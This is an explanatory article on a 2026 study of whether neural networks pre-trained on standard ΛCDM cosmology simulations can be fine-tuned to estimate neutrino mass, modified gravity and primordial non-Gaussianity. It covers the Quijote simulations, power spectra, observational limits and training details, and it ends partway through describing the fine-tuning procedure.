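# How the June 2026 JCAP study tested whether cosmology AI models detect new physics

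## What the study asked, and the background it assumes

Cosmologists estimate the basic properties of the universe, such as how much matter it contains, partly by comparing surveys of the sky with simulated universes. Many now use neural networks for this comparison, training them on simulations whose properties the cosmologists set. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, asked whether a network trained on universes that obey the standard cosmological model can learn to handle new physics from only a few extra simulations. They found that it mostly can, and that the earlier training let networks reach a given overall accuracy with up to about ten times fewer simulations of the new physics. But in one test, on universes with massive neutrinos, the earlier training made the estimates of two parameters worse, because neutrino mass alters the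 data in much the same way as a parameter the network had already learned.

News coverage, such as Gizmodo's *AI Learned How the Universe Works* (2026), calls the system an AI. It is a small neural network that, unlike a chatbot, does not work with language. It takes as input 79 numbers that describe how matter clusters in one simulated universe, and it estimates a handful of parameters. The largest version allowed in the study has three hidden layers (the layers of simple computing units between input and output) with 500 units each, or roughly half a million adjustable numbers in total, which is tiny by current standards.

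### The standard model of cosmology

The "standard model" in the title is the standard model of cosmology, not the Standard Model of particle physics. Cosmologists call it ΛCDM. The Λ (lambda) stands for dark energy whose density stays constant as space expands, and CDM stands for cold dark matter, which moves slowly and gives off no light. The model also includes ordinary matter and Einstein's general relativity. In this model, the young universe is almost uniform, with slight ripples in its density. Gravity draws matter towards the denser places, and over billions of years the ripples grow into galaxies, clusters of galaxies and the vast empty regions between them.

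The model leaves several numbers open, and astronomers have to measure them. The study varied five:

| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the ΛCDM simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Matter of all kinds, as a share of the universe's present energy density | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Ωb | Ordinary matter alone, as a share of the same total | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| h | The present expansion rate, in units of 100 km/s per megaparsec | 0.50 to 0.90 |
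| ns | How the strength of the first ripples depends on their length | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| σ8 | How strongly matter clusters, measured in spheres of radius 8 Mpc/h | 0.60 to 1.00 |

A megaparsec (Mpc) is about 3.26 million light years. Cosmologists usually quote distances in Mpc/h, because distances calculated from the expansion of space depend on the expansion rate. For an h of 0.67, the spheres that define σ8 have a radius of about 39 million light years. σ8 is the typical fractional difference between the amount of matter in a randomly placed sphere of this size and the average, calculated as though the early ripples had kept growing in the simplest way. Simulators often use values near Ωm = 0.32, Ωb = 0.049, h = 0.67, ns = 0.96 and σ8 = 0.83 to represent the real universe. The ranges in the table extend far above and below these values, so a network has to learn each parameter's effects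 across many universes unlike ours.

Each kind of new physics in the study adds something to this list: a mass for neutrinos, a change to the law of gravity, or an unusual statistical pattern in the first ripples. The baseline ΛCDM simulations include none of these. Laboratory experiments have shown that neutrinos have mass, so it counts as new physics here only because the baseline sets it to zero.

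### The power spectrum

A simulated universe is a box full of particles, far too much data for a small network. The authors therefore condensed each one into a curve called the power spectrum. To compute it, one first expresses the density ρ at each place x as a fractional departure from the average density ρ̄:

δ(x) = (ρ(x) − ρ̄) / ρ̄

One then splits δ into waves of different lengths, much as one can split a sound into pure tones. Cosmologists label a wave by its wavenumber, k = 2π/λ, where λ is the wavelength, so a small k means a long wave. The power spectrum P(k) is the average squared strength of the waves with wavenumber k, divided by the volume V of the box:

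P(k) = ⟨|δₖ|²⟩ / V

Matter is lumpy on scales where P(k) is high. The network's 79 inputs are values of this curve at evenly spaced wavenumbers between 0.0089 and 0.5 h/Mpc. These correspond to wavelengths from about 700 down to 13 Mpc/h, or very roughly 3.4 billion to 60 million light years.

The parameters affect the curve differently, which makes it possible to infer their values from it. Raising σ8 lifts the curve. Changing ns tilts it, strengthening short waves relative to long ones or the reverse. Ωm and h help set the scale at which the curve turns over, and ordinary matter adds a series of faint wiggles. These effects overlap, in complicated ways at short wavelengths, where gravity has had time to make the waves interact. A network therefore has to find the combination of parameters that fits the whole curve.

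The power spectrum measures how strong the waves are but not how they line up, so two universes with quite different filaments and voids can share the same curve. This is one reason cosmologists look for other summaries. The study uses one of them, the marked power spectrum, which weights each place by its local density before computing the curve.

### Learning from simulated universes

Going from parameters to a universe is laborious but straightforward: choose the parameters, lay down some ripples, and let a computer work out how gravity moves the matter. Observers face the reverse problem. They have one universe and want its parameters. The usual way to state this is Bayes' rule, which Leander Thiele, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, takes as the starting point of a review of the field:

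p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

Here θ is the set of parameters and x is the data. The left-hand side, the posterior, is the probability of each set of parameters given the data, which is what the observer wants. The prior, p(θ), expresses what the observer assumed beforehand, and p(x) only makes the total equal one. The difficult term is the likelihood, p(x | θ), the probability that a universe with these parameters would produce exactly these data. Thiele (2026) explains in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* that calculating it exactly requires a sum over every arrangement of initial ripples and every pattern of measurement noise that could have led to the same observation. Often one can avoid the sum by assuming that the data scatter around a predictable average in a bell curve. Where that assumption fails, nobody can write the likelihood down in a usable form.

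Simulation-based inference is a way round this. The analyst draws a set of parameters from the prior, simulates a universe with them, condenses it into a summary such as the power spectrum, and stores the summary with the parameters. Repeating this many times produces a training set, from which a network learns to infer parameters from summaries. The analyst then applies the network to summaries of real observations. *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026), which introduces a new set of simulations made for such work, contrasts this method with older analyses that rely on simplified models. Analysts have already applied the method to real data, including three major surveys' maps of how intervening matter distorts the images of distant galaxies.

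In most of this work, the network provides a full probability distribution. It can learn the posterior directly, or it can learn the likelihood (or a closely related ratio), from which the posterior is then calculated. Krishnaraj and colleagues used a simpler network that gives a single estimate for each parameter and is trained to reduce the average squared difference between estimate and truth. An ideal network of this kind would return the mean of the posterior but not its width. Average error is a reasonable measure of whether earlier training helps or hurts, but claiming a measurement of neutrino mass would also require the width. The study uses only simulated universes and does not apply any network to real observations.

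### Why simulations are the bottleneck

This procedure depends on having enough worked examples. Thiele calls limited simulation budgets the critical problem for the method in cosmology and astrophysics, because a network trained on too few examples can return a badly wrong posterior.

The computing time needed to simulate an example depends on what it includes. Yamamoto and Bayer (2026), in *FastPM*, give figures for several ways of simulating the same small box, 25 Mpc/h across. A fast approximate calculation of gravity takes about 1 CPU hour (one processor running for one hour), or 9.5 with finer time steps. A full calculation of gravity takes about 250. Adding gas, star formation and the energy released by exploding stars and black holes raises the total to about 3,000 CPU hours, or four months on a single processor. The existing set of 1,000 such simulations therefore took about three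 million CPU hours. The simulations in Krishnaraj and colleagues' study model only gravity, in boxes 40 times wider, so these figures are a poor guide to that study's computing time, but they give a fair idea of why researchers would hesitate to run another thousand simulations.

New physics increases the computing required in two ways. First, each simulation tends to need more of it. A universe with massive neutrinos, for instance, needs a second population of particles to represent them, which doubles the number of particles in the study's simulations. Second, each new idea needs its own set of simulations. A set for neutrinos has to vary Ωm, σ8 and the other parameters as well as the neutrino mass, because an observer does not know those values either and the network has to recognise the effect of neutrinos whatever they are. Adrian Bayer, who worked on both papers, told Gizmodo that he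 wanted methods that learn efficiently "without requiring huge new simulation suites for every scenario."

### Transfer learning

Transfer learning means reusing what a network learned on one task to learn another. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the network's errors. In the study, training from scratch means ordinary training using only simulations of the new physics.

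The alternative has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from ΛCDM simulations only. In fine-tuning, it starts from the pre-trained weights and continues training on beyond-ΛCDM simulations, which model universes that contain the added ingredient. The study compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same number of beyond-ΛCDM simulations. If the pre-trained network is more accurate, ΛCDM simulations can replace some of the beyond-ΛCDM simulations, which take more computation.

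There is good reason to expect pre-training to help. A universe with modified gravity is still mostly a ΛCDM universe, so a network can learn much of what it needs, such as how the power spectrum responds to ns, from ΛCDM examples, which take less computation to produce. But pre-training could also mislead the network. In the pre-training data, five parameters account for every systematic difference between power spectra, so the network can learn to attribute weak power at short wavelengths to those five alone, even though they are no longer the only possible explanation once neutrinos have mass.

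That worry is much less pressing for the kind of transfer cosmologists had tried before, from simulations that need little computing power to more accurate ones of the same universe. For example, in *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, Saoulis and colleagues (2025) pre-trained networks on maps from simulations with only dark matter and gravity, then fine-tuned them on maps from simulations that also follow gas. This reduced the number of the more demanding simulations they needed by a factor of 8 to 15. A given σ8 means the same in both sets, so fine-tuning mainly has to correct for the inaccuracies of the simpler simulations.

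Krishnaraj and colleagues changed the physics between pre-training and fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned network has to estimate a parameter that did not vary during pre-training and may have to revise what it had learned about the others. The authors call this a "more ambitious question", which seems fair. They also describe it as a test of whether ΛCDM could serve as a foundation model, which is a model that developers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many uses. Large language models are the best-known example. The networks here use the same two-stage procedure, but they are small and each is adapted to one narrow task.

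### Authors and versions

Veena Krishnaraj, Christian Kragh Jespersen and Peter Melchior of Princeton University wrote the paper with Bayer, who was at both Princeton and the Flatiron Institute in New York. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in October 2025. It was first a short paper for a workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. ML4PS (2025) lists it as paper 142 for the workshop's meeting in San Diego on 6 December 2025. The Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics (JCAP) published the study in June 2026, as article 026 of that month's issue. A press release followed on 10 June, and Gizmodo reported on the study the next day.

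The workshop paper and the arXiv version agree closely. In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, Krishnaraj and colleagues report that including "bottleneck structures" in the network increases performance, while in the paper they make the slightly stronger claim that including them gives the best performance of the designs they tried. All numbers quoted from the study come from the 2025 text. The JCAP text was not available for comparison, and its numbers may differ.

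## The simulated universes and the measurements taken from them

Krishnaraj and colleagues ran no new simulations and took all the universes in their study from Quijote, a public library. Villaescusa-Navarro, Hahn and colleagues (2019) released the first 44,100 Quijote simulations, which had taken more than 35 million CPU hours, in *The Quijote simulations*. They intended them for measuring how much a given summary of the data can reveal about the parameters, and for training neural networks. The library now holds more than 82,000 simulations, according to its website. Krishnaraj and colleagues could train on only part of an existing set to see how much accuracy a cosmologist able to run fewer simulations would lose.

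### How the simulations work

Each simulation follows 512³ particles, about 134 million, in a cube 1,000 Mpc/h wide, or nearly 5 billion light years if h is 0.67. Each particle represents a parcel of matter. In a universe with the baseline parameters, its mass is almost a trillion suns, roughly that of the Milky Way with its dark matter, so the simulations are far too coarse to form individual galaxies. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues put the smallest clumps the simulations can resolve at about 2×10¹³ solar masses/h, comparable to a small group of galaxies.

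Each run begins at redshift 127, when distances in the universe were 128 times smaller than today. The software draws a random set of ripples whose strengths follow from the chosen parameters, shifts the particles slightly off a regular grid to match, and gives them starting velocities. The program Gadget-III then repeatedly computes the gravitational pull on every particle and moves the particles forward in time until the present. Because the ripples are random, two universes with identical parameters have different filaments and slightly different power spectra. This scatter is largest for the longest ripples, since only a few of them fit in the box, and it limits how accurate any estimate can be.

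For pre-training, Krishnaraj and colleagues used a set of 32,768 ΛCDM simulations. The project's documentation, Quijote simulations' *Big Sobol Sequence*, names the set after the Sobol sequence, a recipe for choosing points that fill a space of several dimensions evenly, without the clumps and gaps of a random choice. The sets with new physics are much smaller:

| Set | Runs | Added ingredient and range | ΛCDM parameters |
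|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | 32,768 | None | All five vary over the ranges given earlier |
| Massive neutrinos | 2,000 | Mν from 0.01 to 1.0 eV | All five vary |
| Modified gravity | 2,048 | fR0 from −3×10⁻⁴ to 0, and Mν from 0.01 to 1.0 eV | All five vary |
| Equilateral non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | fNL from −600 to 600 | Four vary; Ωb stays at 0.049 |
| Local non-Gaussianity | 1,000 | fNL from −300 to 300 | All five stay at the baseline values |

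The ΛCDM parameters cover the same ranges in every set where they vary, except that Ωb runs only from 0.03 to 0.07 in the neutrino set. Krishnaraj and colleagues give the wider Ωb range for the modified gravity set, but the Quijote project's own page, *Modified Gravity*, lists 0.03 to 0.07 for that set too. The discrepancy is unlikely to matter much.

The sets also differ in how the simulations place particles at the start, which has nothing to do with new physics. The ΛCDM runs use a second-order calculation, while the neutrino and modified-gravity runs use a simpler, first-order one, the Zel'dovich approximation. Quijote simulations' *Latin-hypercubes* documents this for the neutrino set. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues ran 500 extra baseline simulations with the simpler method so that they could measure the effect of neutrinos against runs started the same way. Krishnaraj and colleagues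 pre-trained on one kind of run and fine-tuned on the other, so some of what their networks relearned may have come from the change in numerical method. The effect of this mismatch is probably small compared with that of a neutrino mass of several tenths of an eV, but the study does not separate the two.

### Massive neutrinos

The big bang left the universe full of neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with anything. Experiments on neutrinos changing from one kind to another have shown that at least two of the three masses are above zero. These experiments measure only differences between the squares of the masses, which gives a minimum for the sum, Mν, but no maximum. *Using the Marked Power Spectrum to Detect the Signature of Neutrinos* (Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2020) puts the minimum at about 0.06 eV if one neutrino is much heavier than the other two,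 and 0.1 eV if two are heavy and one is light. For comparison, an electron has a mass of 511,000 eV.

Neutrinos are so light that for most of cosmic history they moved too fast for small clumps of matter to hold them. They count towards Ωm but stream out of growing structures and add little to the gravity that builds them. Matter therefore clusters less at short wavelengths than it would if it were all cold, while the longest waves grow almost as usual. The size of this effect depends on the neutrinos' share of the matter, which is about 0.45% for an Mν of 0.06 eV and 7.5% for 1 eV with the other parameters at their baseline values. In a standard approximation for small masses, power at short wavelengths falls by about eight times this share, so the lightest neutrinos that experiments allow would reduce it by less than 4%. A lower σ8 also weakens the short waves, and this similarity caused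 the study's failure with neutrinos.

The simulations represent neutrinos with 512³ extra particles. Each gets a large random velocity, as in a hot gas, on top of the velocity that gravity gives it. The three kinds of neutrino have equal masses, so in a run with an Mν of 0.3 eV, each kind has a mass of 0.1 eV.

The neutrino runs also vary a parameter called w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, between −1.3 and −0.7. A value of −1 corresponds to the constant dark energy of ΛCDM. With any other value, the density of dark energy changes as space expands. This variation may be why Particle.news' *Transfer Learning Cuts Simulation Costs, Risks Masking New Physics* mistakenly lists evolving dark energy among the kinds of new physics used for fine-tuning. The 2025 text contains no such test. The authors had simulations with different values of w, but they did not use the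 networks to estimate it.

The researchers explain that w cannot be constrained from a single snapshot in real space, which records the true positions of matter at one moment. Astronomers have to infer distances from redshifts, which depend on how space has expanded and on how galaxies move. True positions include neither of these effects. Dark energy also affects how fast structure grows, but σ8 already describes how much has grown by the end, so the snapshot contains hardly any separate information about w. Consistent with this reasoning, the networks learned nothing meaningful about w in early tests, and training them to estimate it seemed only to weaken their performance. The final networks therefore estimated neutrino mass in universes where dark energy also varied, without being given the value of w.

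### Modified gravity

Physicists can derive the equations of general relativity from a single expression called the action, in which gravity appears through R, a measure of the curvature of spacetime. In f(R) gravity, they add a function of R to it. *Exploring Beyond ΛCDM with the Weak Lensing Power Spectrum and Bispectrum* (2026) gives the result as

S = (1/16πG) ∫ d⁴x √−g [R + f(R)] + Sₘ

where G is Newton's constant, the factor √−g makes the integral independent of the choice of coordinates, and Sₘ describes the matter. The derivative of the function, fR = df/dR, behaves like a new field that fills space and carries an extra attractive force. Wayne Hu and Ignacy Sawicki proposed the version used in Quijote. They chose f so that the universe expands almost exactly as in ΛCDM, which means that the differences appear mainly in how structure grows.

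The extra force has a limited range, is at most a third as strong as ordinary gravity, and fades in dense surroundings. *Euclid preparation. Review of forecast constraints on dark energy and modified gravity* (2025) calls this fading the chameleon mechanism. It explains why measurements in the Solar System would not reveal the force. The parameter fR0 is the average value of the field today. When fR0 is zero, the theory reduces to general relativity. As fR0 becomes more negative, the force reaches further and acts in denser places.

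Matter therefore clusters more strongly at short wavelengths, whereas neutrinos weaken clustering there. All 2,048 modified-gravity runs also contain massive neutrinos, so a network trained on them has to estimate seven parameters and separate two new effects that partly cancel.

Modified gravity also makes σ8 ambiguous. One definition, σ8(MG), describes the clustering that results from the modified law. The other, σ8(LCDM), describes the clustering that the same early ripples would have produced under general relativity. Krishnaraj and colleagues trained their networks to estimate σ8(LCDM), "for consistency" with the pre-training data. The Quijote documentation recommends σ8(MG) over σ8(LCDM), and the strength of the early ripples over both.

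The study's definition of σ8 keeps it tied to the early universe but changes its relation to the power spectrum. In pre-training, stronger clustering at a given Ωm and ns generally means a higher σ8. In a universe with a large extra force, the network has to output a lower σ8 than it would for the same clustering in pre-training. With σ8(MG), more of what it had learned would have carried over unchanged. The study does not compare the two definitions, so it is hard to say how much the choice affected the results.

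### Primordial non-Gaussianity

In ΛCDM, the early ripples are Gaussian, meaning that waves of different lengths are statistically independent. The power spectrum of such ripples fully describes their statistics. Many cosmologists think the ripples arose during inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion, and some versions of inflation predict slight correlations between the waves. The parameter fNL measures the strength of these correlations.

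Coulton, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Quijote-PNG*, describe how to put them into a simulation. For the local type, one starts with a Gaussian version φ of the gravitational potential, squares it at every point, subtracts the mean, multiplies by fNL and adds the result back:

Φ(x) = φ(x) + fNL [φ(x)² − ⟨φ²⟩]

The ripples in φ are only a few parts in 100,000, so even an fNL of 300 changes them by only about 1%. Squaring φ links long waves to short ones, so short waves are stronger in some large regions than in others. The equilateral type mainly links waves of similar length, and making it requires filtering the waves before and after multiplying them. Simple models of inflation with one slowly changing field predict almost no local non-Gaussianity, while models with several fields can produce a measurable amount. Equilateral non-Gaussianity would point to particular kinds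 of interaction during inflation.

fNL has a small, smooth effect on the power spectrum of matter today. Coulton and colleagues found that rescaling the curve reproduces most of this effect, which makes fNL hard to tell apart from σ8. When they treated the ΛCDM parameters and several types of non-Gaussianity as unknown at the same time, the power spectrum contained "negligible information" about fNL. The bispectrum was much more informative because it measures how sets of three waves line up, so it responds directly to the links that fNL describes.

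Krishnaraj and colleagues gave the networks only the power spectrum for these universes, so a network could probably learn little about fNL from the equilateral runs, with or without pre-training. The local runs are artificially easy because σ8 and the other ΛCDM parameters never change, so any systematic change in the power spectrum must come from non-Gaussianity. The researchers included this set to see what happens when the ΛCDM parameters are distributed differently in pre-training and fine-tuning.

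### The marked power spectrum

For the neutrino runs, the authors trained networks on two kinds of input. One was the ordinary power spectrum and the other was the marked power spectrum, which Massara and colleagues had proposed as a way to weigh neutrinos. To compute it, one averages the density within a sphere around each particle, gives the particle a weight (the mark) that depends on this local density, and then calculates the power spectrum of the weighted particles. The mark is

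m(x) = [(1 + δₛ) / (1 + δₛ + δ_R(x))]ᵖ

Here δ_R(x) is the fractional departure from the average density within a sphere of radius R around x. The exponent p sets how strongly the mark depends on density, and a positive p gives more weight to emptier regions. The constant δₛ softens this dependence. Massara and colleagues tried 125 combinations of R, p and δₛ. Among the combinations for which they considered the simulations reliable, R = 10 Mpc/h, p = 2 and δₛ = 0.25 gave the tightest forecast constraint on neutrino mass.

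With these settings, a particle in a region of average density has a weight of 1. The weight is about 5.2 in a void with 30% of the average density and about 0.15 in a region with three times the average, so a particle in the void counts 35 times as much as one in the dense region. This more than makes up for the void having fewer particles. Density multiplied by weight is about 1.5 in the void and 0.4 in the dense region, so the voids become the peaks of the marked map.

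Voids are a good place to look for neutrinos because neutrinos make up a larger share of the matter there than anywhere else. Dark matter and ordinary matter have moved out of the voids into the surrounding filaments, while the fast-moving neutrinos remain spread more evenly. The densest clumps strongly influence the ordinary power spectrum, while voids contribute little to it.

Besides emphasising voids, the marked spectrum contains some of the information about how waves line up that an ordinary power spectrum discards, because its weights depend on the density itself. In *What does the Marked Power Spectrum Measure?*, Philcox, Massara and Spergel (2020) worked out the theory and found that the mark transfers information from small, strongly clumped scales to long waves. They also found that their equations are unreliable for the present-day universe when the averaging spheres are small.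 In that case, simulations are the natural way to predict the marked spectrum, which makes it a good candidate for networks trained on them.

Massara and colleagues used 22,000 Quijote simulations to forecast the smallest errors that each statistic could achieve from a box of this size:

| Parameter and type of matter | Error from the ordinary power spectrum | Error from the marked power spectrum |
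|---|---|---|
| Mν, all matter | 0.83 eV | 0.017 eV |
| Mν, all matter except neutrinos | 1.4 eV | 0.50 eV |
| σ8, all matter | 0.013 | 0.0019 |
| σ8, all matter except neutrinos | 0.080 | 0.030 |

The reported improvement for neutrino mass is a factor of 47 for all matter and 2.8 without the neutrinos. The larger factor is hard to achieve because no telescope can map all matter in three dimensions. Galaxies mostly trace the matter other than neutrinos. Gravitational lensing, the bending of light by mass, responds to all matter but gives a flattened map. The forecasts also leave out the effect of waves longer than the simulation box.

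*The constraining power of the Marked Power Spectrum* (2024) further qualifies this result. In a theoretical calculation for neutrinos and some kinds of non-Gaussianity, it finds that the ordinary and marked power spectra together give no tighter constraints than the ordinary power spectrum with the bispectrum. The marked spectrum is therefore a convenient way to obtain information that other statistics also contain.

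These forecasts describe the best possible precision near one baseline universe, where all the parameters are roughly known. A network that must handle the whole range of Quijote universes will do worse. The comparison between the two inputs matters more to the study than the absolute errors. The marked spectrum is much more sensitive to Mν and also to σ8, so a network that has learned to estimate σ8 from it must change more when neutrinos have mass.

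### How the simulated ranges compare with observations

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues describe Quijote's universes as ranging "from realistic models to extreme scenarios". Observers have already ruled out most of the range simulated for the added ingredients.

The tightest limits on neutrino mass combine galaxy surveys with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the faint light left over from the hot early universe. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's survey of galaxies and quasars, puts Mν below 0.0592 eV at 95% confidence, assuming ΛCDM. This leaves practically no room above the minimum of about 0.06 eV from laboratory experiments. If dark energy can change with time, the limit rises to 0.166 eV, or 0.128 eV when the analysis includes a set of supernovae.

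Other data give different results. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) finds a limit of 0.14 eV in ΛCDM with the CMB included. It attributes DESI's tendency towards very low neutrino masses to the low Ωm that DESI's distance measurements favour. The choice of CMB data can also matter. In *Relaxing DESI DR2 BAO Constraints on ∑m_ν with Planck and SPT-3G 2018* (2026), older South Pole Telescope observations could generally be reconciled with DESI and massive neutrinos once the analysis included supernovae, but newer ones could not.

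Limits on the summed neutrino mass, Mν, are far weaker without the CMB. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) allows dark energy to change and finds Mν below about 1.0 eV from DESI with minimal outside information, and below 0.144 eV with the CMB. The best direct laboratory limit, from the KATRIN experiment, is 0.45 eV for the electron neutrino. If the three masses are nearly equal, that allows a sum of about 1.35 eV, more than any value in the simulations. A range up to 1 eV is therefore close to what an analyst would have to consider when measuring neutrino masses from galaxies alone.

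For modified gravity, *Testing Scale-Dependent Modified Gravity with DESI DR1* (2026) collects the current limits on the size of fR0. The strongest cosmological limit, from galaxy clusters and the CMB, is 4.79×10⁻⁶. Astrophysical observations on much smaller scales give 10⁻⁸, which would exclude essentially every run in the set. *Cosmological constraints on viable f(R) models using weak lensing* (2026) reports a weaker limit from gravitational lensing, 6.63×10⁻⁵ at 68% confidence. The Euclid review quotes an older limit of 6.3×10⁻⁴, which would have allowed the entire simulated range.

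The best measurements of fNL come from the Planck satellite's maps of the CMB. For the local type, *Stochastic Gravitational Waves from Modulated Reheating* (2025) quotes Planck's value of −0.9 ± 5.1. Planck's 2018 analysis gave −26 ± 47 for the equilateral type. *Constraints on primordial non-Gaussianity from Planck PR4 data* (2025) reduces both uncertainties by a few per cent. Galaxy surveys are approaching Planck's precision for the local type. *Local primordial non-Gaussianity using cross-correlations of DESI tracers* (2026) finds 2.1, with an uncertainty of between 8 and 9, and *Measuring local primordial non-Gaussianity from the clustering of DESI DR1 LRGs* (2026) finds −3 ± 12 with a different method. All these results are consistent with zero.

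Since each set spreads its values evenly, one can estimate how many runs fall within the limits:

| Added parameter | Region that observations allow | Approximate number of runs inside |
|---|---|---|
| Mν | 0.06 to 0.166 eV (dark energy may change) | 210 of 2,000 |
| fR0 | −4.79×10⁻⁶ to 0 | 33 of 2,048 |
| Equilateral fNL | −120 to 68 (two standard errors) | 160 of 1,000 |
| Local fNL | −11 to 9 (two standard errors) | 34 of 1,000 |

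These counts overstate how many runs are realistic, because they don't take the other parameters into account. Only three or four of the modified-gravity runs satisfy the limits on fR0 and neutrino mass together, and most of those will have an Ωm or σ8 unlike that of the real universe.

Such universes are useful for training because large effects stand out from the random scatter between simulations, so a network can learn to recognize them. A wide range of masses also keeps the analysis independent of earlier measurements. A network trained only on masses below 0.17 eV would tend to estimate a mass below 0.17 eV regardless of the data.

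The average errors are hard to interpret. Krishnaraj and colleagues rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and an error of 0.1 on that scale corresponds to about 0.1 eV in neutrino mass, 3×10⁻⁵ in fR0 and 60 in local fNL. Each of these is comparable to or larger than the entire range that observations still allow. A network can achieve a low average error on neutrino mass by distinguishing 0.3 eV from 0.8 eV, but observers today need to distinguish 0.06 eV from 0.1 eV.

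Pre-training could be more useful in that narrow region than across the full range, because a universe with an Mν of 0.06 eV is so close to ΛCDM that a pre-trained network would start with nearly correct estimates of the other parameters. But it could also be less useful, because a change of a few per cent in the power spectrum is easy to mistake for a slightly lower σ8.

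## The neural network and how it was pre-trained and fine-tuned

Krishnaraj and colleagues used a fully connected network, one of the simplest kinds, in which every unit in a layer receives a number from every unit in the layer before it. The network is easiest to understand by following one example through it, such as a universe with an Mν of 0.3 eV and a σ8 of 0.834.

### From a power spectrum to a set of estimates

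The network takes as input 79 values of a simulated universe's power spectrum or marked power spectrum. Neighbouring values are about 0.0063 h/Mpc apart in wavenumber, which is 2π divided by the width of the simulated box, the natural spacing of the waves that fit inside it. Because the spacing is even, most of the input describes short waves, with 64 of the 79 values covering wavelengths below about 63 Mpc/h. Many analysts would first take the logarithm of the values, since power varies by more than a factor of ten over this range, but the authors do not say whether they did.

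Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the 79 values by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₉x₇₉ + b)

The activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Without this change in slope at zero, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, and the network could learn only straight-line relationships. Any further hidden layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's results.

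The output layer has one unit per parameter. It also computes weighted sums, but passes them through the sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The rescaled parameter values lie in the same range. For the example universe, the correct outputs are 0.585 for σ8 and about 0.29 for Mν. The researchers used the wider ΛCDM range for Ωb throughout, so a given output corresponds to the same Ωb value before and after transfer.

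The sigmoid keeps every estimate within the range used for scaling. If that range is 0.01 to 1 eV for neutrino mass, as in the simulations, the network cannot return a mass of zero, however closely the input resembles a ΛCDM universe.

### How the network learns

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (estimate − truth)² over the parameters and simulations. After each batch of 32 simulations, the software calculates the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradient to update the weights.

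The optimiser was AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, developed from an earlier method called Adam. In the form that most software uses, it changes each weight w as follows:

new w = w − α [m / (√v + ε) + λw]

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full method also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) Dividing by √v makes the step size depend mainly on the learning rate, α, and much less on the size of the gradient. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero at a rate set by λ, which makes the network less likely to depend on a few very large weights.

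Krishnaraj and colleagues set the optimiser's β₁, which controls how quickly old gradients fade from the average m, to 0.5 instead of Loshchilov and Hutter's default of 0.9. The average therefore covers roughly the last two batches instead of the usual ten, so the network responds faster to each new batch but its updates are less steady. Krishnaraj and colleagues do not explain this choice.

They used 70% of each set of simulations for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. For massive neutrinos, that meant 1,400, 300 and 300 simulations. Training stopped when the validation error had not improved by more than 10⁻⁶ in 50 epochs (passes through the training data), or after 1,000 epochs. Stopping early matters because a large network can memorise a small training set. With six outputs, the largest network allowed has about 544,000 weights and biases, far more than the 1,400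 neutrino simulations used for training.

When the researchers reduced the training set, they kept the validation and test sets at full size. Even when a network trained on only 50 neutrino simulations, they used another 300 to decide when to stop training. Yamamoto and Bayer do much the same in their later study, with 100 validation simulations, and state that their simulation counts exclude them. Someone who could run only 50 simulations would have to take the validation examples from those 50.

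### The search for good settings

Some choices have to be made before training starts, such as the number of layers. Krishnaraj and colleagues left these to Optuna, a free program that tries out many combinations. It could choose:

- up to three hidden layers, each with between 4 and 500 units
- the learning rate
- the strength of weight decay
- the dropout rate, which is the share of units that the software randomly switches off at each training step so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them.

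The smallest network this allows, with one hidden layer of four units, has only 350 weights and biases if it has six outputs.

Each search consisted of 100 trials. Optuna chose the settings for new trials using the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which compares the settings of the best trials so far with those of the rest and favours values more common among the best. It also stopped unpromising trials early, which is called pruning. *Optuna* (2019), the paper that introduced the program, reports that combining efficient searching with pruning makes much better use of computing resources.

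The 2025 text does not specify which settings the search could change during fine-tuning. The number and size of the layers must have stayed fixed, because the pre-trained weights would not fit a network of a different shape. In their own work, Yamamoto and Bayer also kept the pre-trained network's architecture for fine-tuning, and their search adjusted only the learning rate and the number of epochs.

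If the earlier study worked the same way, its comparison was slightly uneven. A network trained from scratch on 50 simulations could take a shape suited to that number, while a fine-tuned network had to keep the shape that had worked best for thousands of ΛCDM simulations, which is likely to be larger. Some of the difference between the two networks' results could come from their shapes, but it is difficult to say how much because the study does not list the settings that the searches found.

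### The two stages

The procedure that Krishnaraj and colleagues preferred has the following steps:

1. Build a network with an output for every parameter of the target universes. For massive neutrinos that means six outputs: the five ΛCDM parameters and one dummy node. Modified gravity needs two dummy nodes, since those universes also contain massive neutrinos.
2. Pre-train this network on ΛCDM simulations. Calculate the error from the five ΛCDM outputs only, and search learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹.
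3. Keep all the weights, and assign each dummy node to one of the new parameters.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on beyond-ΛCDM simulations. Calculate the error from all the outputs, and search learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

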